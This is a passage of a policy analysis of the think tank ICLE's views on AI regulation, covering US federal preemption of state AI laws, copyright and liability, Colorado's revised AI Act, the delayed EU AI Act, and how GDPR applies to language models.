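ICLE is more persuasive about rules that assume a person is at the controls. Federal standards require a car's brakes to be operated by foot. In January 2018, General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car. The regulator took 15 months to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 without having received an answer. ICLE wants the rules to specify results, such as staying in lane and avoiding obstacles, and leave the method open.

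It is hard to see a good objection to this, since a pedal adds no safety in a car that nobody drives. But it is somewhat at odds with the advice to hold back AI-specific rules. A standard for how well software must avoid obstacles is such a rule, and regulators would have to write it before they had a long record of driverless cars to learn from.

### The preemption proposal

ICLE wants Congress to bar states from regulating the design, development, training and validation of AI models. States could still apply general laws on fraud, discrimination and safety to the use of AI, and federal agencies could set performance standards in their own fields.

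The template is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which forbids state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". This is an awkward model for a plan meant to leave consumer protection alone, because the Supreme Court has read "related to" very broadly. In 1992 the Court stopped states from using their general consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. In 1995 it blocked passengers' consumer-fraud claims over a frequent-flyer program, though it let their contract claims go ahead. If Congress used the same phrase for AI, it would need to add a clear exception for general state law.

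ICLE wants a statute because it doubts that the courts will help. The Constitution already limits state laws that burden commerce between states, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Producers could keep separate herds for California or stop selling there. ICLE argues that AI developers have no such choice, because they cannot train a different model for each state. The developer of an open model also cannot stop people from using it in New York, so the developer has to follow the strictest state's law or not release the model at all.

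This argument is a good one for open models and for any state rule about how to train models. It fits ICLE's own example, California's AB 2013, less well. That law makes developers of generative AI publish documentation about their training data, which a developer can do once, for everyone, without changing the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also block users in one state or change what they see, so its position is closer to that of the pork producers.

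ICLE's figures make the patchwork of state laws look worse than it was. ICLE reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025, but most bills never become law. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, cites a count of 107 laws passed in 41 states in 2024. Many dealt with sexual images or political advertising, and others set up study groups or funded research. Only Colorado's put extensive duties on developers, though California and New York have since passed laws for developers of the most advanced models.

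The other figure is a projection that differing state privacy laws would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, with small businesses bearing at least $200 billion of that. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation published it in January 2022, when only three states had comprehensive privacy laws, yet ICLE introduces it by saying that the cost of premature regulation "is not speculative". Gregory Szewczyk, a lawyer who advises companies on these laws, said in 2026 that they had since settled around a common standard, although small differences still cost his clients money. He fears that AI laws will diverge more because they have no such standard yet. His concern is reasonable and supports ICLE's case better than the $1 trillion projection does.

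Fu and Phillips-Robins also looked at how Congress had handled earlier technologies, from aircraft to genetically modified food. They found that it "does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement". Airlines fit this pattern, since Congress stopped controlling fares in 1978 but the FAA kept regulating safety. They add that, under Supreme Court precedent, a preemption law must regulate private actors and cannot simply give orders to states. ICLE's template probably meets that requirement, because the Court treats the airline act as giving airlines a right to set their own fares and routes.

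ICLE's plan has a practical gap because sector agencies can set standards for cars, medical devices and loans, but no agency specializes in general-purpose models. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal rules is strongest for these models. ICLE's March 2025 plan, which included transparency standards, was closer to what Congress has usually done than the October version was.

### What counts as a general law?

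The plan also depends on telling general laws from AI laws. Stout discussed this with Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) in April 2026 on Consumer Finance Monitor's podcast *The White House AI Framework*. Bullock said that nobody quite knows what "generally applicable" means. He gave the example of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids imitating a singer's voice with any technology, although in practice only AI can do this. Stout's example was an AI company that quietly gives subscribers less than its terms promise. He said a state could punish that as a deceptive practice because it is a contract problem and has nothing to do with design.

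Stout is surely right about his example, but many cases fall between the two. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to self-harm, the parents might sue under ordinary product-liability law. That law is general, but to win they may have to prove that the company designed the model badly, and a verdict for them would affect how developers everywhere train models. ICLE would keep state tort law and bar state rules on design, which doesn't settle this case. Stout expected lawyers to "have a lot of fun litigating this", but his own view was that a general law protecting children should apply to any harmful product, with or without AI.

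LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) reports finding no cases that do much to clarify the phrase "generally applicable", and predicts that its meaning will remain unclear for some years. Preemption would then replace one kind of uncertainty with another. Scott Babwah Brennan of New York University, whom Hemphill quotes in an article on AI governance, thinks uncertainty harms innovation more than complicated compliance does.

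### The White House framework

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a single national standard. Stout called it prudent, and said that splitting core technical rules among 50 states would be "an act of self-sabotage", in ICLE's *Executive Order to Establish Unified National AI Standard Secures U.S. Competitiveness* (2025). The order led to a three-page list of recommendations to Congress, which the White House published on 20 March 2026. Stout said the same day that it "largely gets the fundamentals right", according to ICLE (2026), but that Congress and the courts would have to settle copyright and the limits of state power. It has a lot in common with ICLE's proposals of the previous October:

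| Subject | ICLE, October 2025 | White House, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State rules on developing models | Preempt | Preempt |
| General state law | Keep | Keep, including laws on fraud and child safety |
| State penalties for developers over other people's misuse | Not addressed | Preempt |
| New AI regulator | No; use existing agencies | No; use existing agencies |
| Trials under relaxed rules | Waivers and pilot programmes | Regulatory sandboxes |
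| Protection of children | Not addressed | Age checks and parental controls |

The similarity does not prove that ICLE influenced the framework. According to Bullock, the failed House moratorium already exempted generally applicable laws, months before ICLE's October comments. ICLE had asked for preemption before the House proposed it, but so had OpenAI, in its own comments on the Action Plan. Bullock attributes the framework's approach to David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and sees it as a break from the July 2025 Action Plan, which had 28 pages of specific proposals and much narrower preemption. He advised companies to spend nothing on preparing for the framework because it would not pass. Stout saw it more as an opening offer, parts of which might be included in other bills.

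### Copyright and liability for AI output

The framework leaves it to the courts to decide whether developers may train models on copyrighted work without permission. Stout supports this, and so far ICLE's position suits the AI companies. In its March 2025 comments, ICLE argued that licensing each work would be impossible, because a model trains on billions of works and each adds less value than a deal would cost. Even Isaac Asimov's collected works are a tiny part of everything written in English. A collective licence, like the ones that pay songwriters, would miss many independent creators. The argument is weaker than it seems, because a tiny value per work can still add up to a large total, and ICLE accepts that a collective scheme could cover major publishers and image libraries.

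ICLE disagrees with developers about liability for what models produce. It suggested giving people enforceable claims against AI imitations of their likeness or "distinctive style", as well as stronger rights to credit. Copyright does not protect style, so this would be a new liability for AI companies. In 2023, Stout and colleagues also wrote that image and video generators unable to show permission for their training data had "a high likelihood of copyright infringement". By April 2026, Stout was stressing that a similar style is not the same as copying, though he added that he might be wrong. This is compatible with the earlier proposal, because a right over style need not be part of copyright, but the emphasis had shifted in the developers' favour.

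Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2021), Manne, Stout and Sperry proposed that platforms should keep this protection only if they take reasonable care to prevent illegal conduct. Large platforms had little reason to welcome the proposal, which was based on the argument that a platform can sometimes stop a harm more cheaply than anyone else.

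The paper predates ChatGPT. Section 230 covers only information that comes from "another" provider, so a chatbot that writes its own answers has a weaker claim to protection than a site that hosts posts. The courts have not settled the point. Under the paper's reasoning, the developer would often be responsible, because nobody else can change the model. In the podcast, however, Stout asked for restraint in making developers liable for what third parties do with their systems, because the burden would fall hardest on small firms. Bullock replied that existing law already gives developers much of that protection, and holds them liable mainly when they design a product negligently and could have foreseen the harm.

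### Colorado and Congress in 2026

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, ICLE's main example of a burdensome state law, never took effect. The legislature delayed it to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). When automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, the new law requires transparency and documentation and gives those consumers certain rights. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, the state senate's majority leader and a sponsor of the new law, called the old one "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation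 bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

ICLE can fairly say that Colorado legislated too early, but the state corrected the mistake before the law took effect and without help from Congress. This is evidence against Manne's premise that bad rules last, and it removes the best example of one state setting policy for the whole country.

In Congress, proposals to preempt state AI laws now come with conditions that ICLE has not asked for. On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the leading AI companies would be audited twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes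 three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The power to block models is close to the licensing that Stout and colleagues opposed in 2023.

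In his own writing, Stout now takes the dangers more seriously than he did then. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), he answered the question of whether AI is risky with "Of course it is", then asked where exactly the risk arises. In the April podcast, he said he expected developers of models that can find software flaws to delay public release and work with the government first. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July, he complained in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) that AI policy "keeps regulating the wrong thing". In another 2026 post, listed in *The Archives* of his writing, he compared AI to malware, which is hard to contain and most dangerous where people use it, and concluded that the country should invest in defences.

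The November 2026 midterms have made a deal on Stout's terms less likely. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state rules to persist after the Democratic gains and thinks any federal standard could come with tougher oversight.

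## The EU AI Act and rules in other countries

In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, a general statute that imposes duties before anyone has shown harm. ICLE advises American lawmakers against this kind of law. Mikołaj Barczentewicz, ICLE's specialist in European technology law, had criticised drafts of the Act since 2021. He is at least as worried about the EU's older data protection law, the GDPR, and how regulators might apply it to language models.

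### How the AI Act sorts systems

Most duties under the AI Act depend on what an AI system is used for. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law bans nine practices, including social scoring and the mass scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha, 2025) describes two groups of high-risk systems: AI in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices, and listed uses in eight fields, including hiring, essential services, policing and border control. Chatbots and other limited-risk systems are subject only to disclosure duties, and most software has no new duties. Separate rules require developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to document their models and respect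 copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks".

### ICLE's objections

Barczentewicz first objected to the definition of AI. In *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz 2021), a paper for another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, he argued that the draft covered a wide range of ordinary software and would therefore be needlessly expensive. In a later brief, which ICLE (2022) summarised in a press release, he warned that the Act could end up governing all software. He also feared that the ban on social scoring might outlaw the risk scores that lenders and insurers use, and he suspected the drafters of "conflating science and science fiction" when they banned subliminal techniques.

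Legislators partly addressed Barczentewicz's concerns. They dropped the Commission's annex of AI techniques and adopted a definition modelled on the OECD's, under which a system must infer from its inputs how to produce its outputs. The final ban on social scoring applies only where a score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list instead. The definition is still broad, but this matters less than Barczentewicz implied, because the Act can class a program as AI without imposing any duties. His concern about cost is better founded, since lenders now have a good deal of compliance work.

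By March 2024, when the European Parliament adopted the Act, he was much less certain about it. In a statement published by ICLE (2024), he said that the Act focused on restraining AI and paid very little attention to supporting European developers. But he found it "difficult to say" whether the Act would have much effect, good or bad, because so much depended on implementing rules that nobody had yet designed. He saw some hope that the framework would be friendlier to innovation than its text suggested.

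He objected more firmly to what the Act left out. He said developers in Europe risked having "myopic enforcers" apply privacy and copyright law disproportionately, without treating technological and economic growth as serious values. In his view, legislators had given up the chance to make a considered decision about this, and had justified doing so by falsely claiming that existing laws were clear enough.

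This is hard to reconcile with ICLE's position in the United States, where it argues that existing law is mostly adequate and that legislators should hold back. In Europe, its scholar blames existing law for the main problem and regrets that legislators held back. The two positions are consistent if laws should be judged by whether they weigh costs against benefits. But then ICLE cannot favor a law just because it is general or already on the books, and has to defend existing law statute by statute.

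### What companies report

For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025), Hacker, Kilian and Costas consulted people who have to comply with the Act, through 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. They chose a mix of civil society groups and companies, from small to large, in industries such as banking, health care and car making. Two researchers coded the transcripts by theme. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry group, gave the team access to its networks.

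A sample like this can show what kinds of problems exist, but not how common they are or what they cost. Companies also had an incentive to complain, because the Commission was about to propose changes to the law.

Most of them still supported the Act's aims. The software company SAP preferred one European law to 27 national ones, and contrasted this with the United States, where each state is looking at AI in its own way. ICLE also argues against a patchwork of laws, but SAP used the argument to support a strict common rule.

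The interviews support ICLE's argument about cost, although companies complained as much about duplication as about strictness. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with German banking rules. For the medical software company Tiplu, human oversight was the only really new element. An alliance of small digital firms said the rules conflict, because a company may need sensitive personal data to test whether its system discriminates, but data protection law restricts the use of such data.

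Small companies struggled most. Some firms avoided high-risk products, and some customers put off buying AI or turned to large suppliers, which seemed legally safer. Several interviewees expected big American companies to benefit because they can absorb the cost, much as Stout and colleagues had predicted for an American licensing system. But the interviews are weak evidence of how heavy the burden is. The head of research at Empion, a recruiting company, called compliance "virtually impossible" for smaller companies but also said the requirements were "by no means unfeasible", since much of the documentation was good engineering practice anyway.

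The companies' trouble with definitions also differed from what Barczentewicz had predicted. They mostly struggled to tell whether a product was high-risk, and who was responsible once one firm had modified another's model. BMW pointed out that a company that fine-tunes a model heavily can take on duties, such as having a copyright strategy, that only the original developer can fulfil. Most interviewees wanted technical standards and clear guidance rather than a reopening of the Act, and the companies also wanted more time.

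### The opposite criticism

Other critics think the Act protects people too little. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, argues that technology companies and member states lobbied successfully to weaken it, and that it now relies too much on companies certifying themselves. The exceptions are also wide: the ban on inferring people's race or religion from biometric data, for example, does not fully bind the police. Smuha adds that a provider can decide for itself whether a system on the high-risk list really is high-risk, and so whether the duties apply.

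Both sides could be right about the Act. A company that certifies itself still has to pay people to write the documents, and if nobody outside the company checks them, the public gets little for the money. But Wachter wants outside audits and more bans, which would cost more, while Barczentewicz wants a narrower law. Choosing between them requires knowing how much harm the high-risk duties prevent, and there is no record of that because those duties do not apply yet.

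### The delay of 2026

The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament 2026) records that Parliament approved an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June. The duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products have been delayed by a year to 2 August 2028.

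The main reason was a lack of technical standards. Official European standards turn the Act's general duties into steps an engineer can follow, and the Act presumes that a company following them complies. The Commission asked for standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

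Much of the Act went ahead, including the chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025. The omnibus also added a ban, effective this December, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and towards sector rules because applying both might lead to overlaps. An industrial engineering company had complained to Hacker and colleagues about such overlaps.

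These events support what Barczentewicz said in 2024 better than what he said in 2021. He was right that much would depend on the implementing rules, since their absence forced the delay. By changing the rules for machinery, legislators also conceded that some of the duties were redundant. But they kept the Act's main provisions and risk categories, and they postponed the high-risk duties because the tools for complying were late, without deciding that the duties were a mistake.

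In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks lawmakers should have decided that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If Raposo is right, a flawed rule has survived its first revision, which fits Manne's premise that bad rules last better than Colorado's experience fits it. Postponement also has a drawback. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group, told Hacker and colleagues that a formal postponement would protect even deliberate and very serious violations, and that authorities would be lenient at first in any case.

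### Personal data and language models

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to almost any processing of personal data, whatever the technology. ICLE usually recommends technology-neutral laws of this kind, but the GDPR fits language models badly in three places.

The first is the legal basis for training. Anyone who processes personal data needs one, and a developer that trains a model on billions of web pages cannot ask everyone named on them for consent. Developers therefore tend to rely on "legitimate interest". In December 2024, the board of European data protection authorities set out the test for this (EDPB, 2024). The developer must identify a legitimate interest and show that the processing is necessary for it and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. According to *Should the GDPR Prohibit AI?* (Barczentewicz, 2024), some activists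 at a consultation the month before had favoured a reading that would in effect prohibit some AI research and business uses. The board did not go that far, but each developer must still show that its own processing meets the test.

The second problem is accuracy, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and language models sometimes make things up. The Network Law Review recounts that ChatGPT once made up a sexual harassment case and named a real law professor as one of the accused. Some activists conclude that a model is illegal unless its developer can make false statements about real people technically impossible, which no developer can do.

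In *AI hallucinations, EU GDPR, and the importance of cautious optimism*, Barczentewicz rejects the word "impossible". He argues that accuracy is not an absolute duty and that a provider breaks the law only if it fails to take proportionate steps within its power, such as filtering outputs or training the model to refuse questions about private people. He adds that an output about a person need not come from data stored in the model. If a user asks about "John Smith", for example, the model may guess that he is a man. He accepts that some people appear so often in the training data that the model holds information about them.

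Proportionality depends on what language models are for. Barczentewicz reasons that if they are mainly creative tools, the accuracy rule may hardly apply to their outputs, but courts could also accept tighter limits on training data because less would be lost. He prefers to see them as successors to search engines. The EU's Court of Justice declined to apply data protection law in its strictest form to search engines, partly because they help people find information. He thinks similar flexibility now would avoid holding back the development of a young technology.

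The analogy is useful, but it also weakens his argument. A search engine points to a page that somebody else wrote, while a chatbot can produce an accusation that nobody ever made. The more people use chatbots to look up facts, the more damage a false accusation does. His standard of proportionate steps is sensible, but the steps should become more demanding as chatbots replace search engines.

Erasure is the third problem and technically the hardest. A company can delete a person's row from a database, but a trained model's knowledge is spread across billions of numerical weights, so there is no single record to delete. Search engines again suggest a possible solution. When someone asks to be delisted, a search engine stops showing certain results for their name but usually keeps the page in its index. A developer could similarly block outputs about a person without changing the model's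 weights. This would protect people from most users of a hosted chatbot, but not from someone who downloads an open model and removes the filter.

Regulators have so far taken a middle course. They will judge case by case whether a model is anonymous, and so whether the GDPR applies to the model itself, according to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024). *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* notes that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete the training data or even the model, but that unlawful training does not automatically make later use of the model unlawful. In November 2024, the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million, citing the rules on legal basis and accuracy among others, and ordered a six-month public information campaign, Chiara (2025) reports. OpenAI said it would appeal. In May 2025, a Cologne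 court refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training its models on users' public posts, and accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis.

None of this amounts to the prohibition that Barczentewicz feared, but developers still have little certainty. Legislators may still make the considered decision he asked for. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, which Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia listed as under negotiation in their talk, *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*.

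Marar wrote on the blog in March 2026 that, according to a 2022 study, 33% fewer new apps than expected entered the European market after the GDPR. The best-known study from that year, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, reports that about a third of existing apps left Google's app store and that the entry of new apps fell by half. If Marar meant this study, he confused exits with entries and understated the fall in new apps. Either figure represents a serious loss, but neither measures AI development or shows how much the lost apps had depended on data that their users would rather have kept private.

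### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on very large platforms. It applies to seven companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking.com, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Regulation that Cried Wolf*. The Act could apply to AI, since virtual assistants are among the services it can cover. An AI feature inside a service that the Commission has already designated, such as Google Search, may also fall under that service's rules, including the ban on ranking one's own products above competitors'. Article 5(2) stops these companies from combining personal data from different services without the user's consent, which could limit the data they use to train AI.

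Manne and Auer's evidence that the firms with the most data did not take the early lead in AI weakens the competition case for applying Article 5(2) to training. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, so the rule would restrict Google and Meta but not two of their strongest competitors. But the rule also gives users a say over their own data, a purpose that does not depend on which firms lead. The Cologne court saw no breach in Meta's plans because Meta was not linking data about the same person across services. That was a preliminary ruling by one national court, and other courts could read the article more broadly.

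### Britain and Brazil

Britain has no general AI statute. It leaves existing regulators to apply common principles in their own fields, which is close to what ICLE wants from American agencies. According to IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm*, Britain's data protection regulator deals with false statements about people by focusing more on a system's outputs and the context of its use than on the model's inner workings. This is similar to Barczentewicz's approach, and Britain reached it under data protection law inherited from the EU. The problems he sees in the GDPR may therefore lie more in how regulators enforce it than in its text.

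Brazil has leaned towards the European model. In December 2024 its Senate passed a bill that would ban some uses of AI and put extra duties on high-risk systems. Barczentewicz's early objections about breadth and cost are relevant there too. Europe's later delays are also relevant, because a country that adopts the EU's risk categories will need the technical standards that the EU failed to produce on time.
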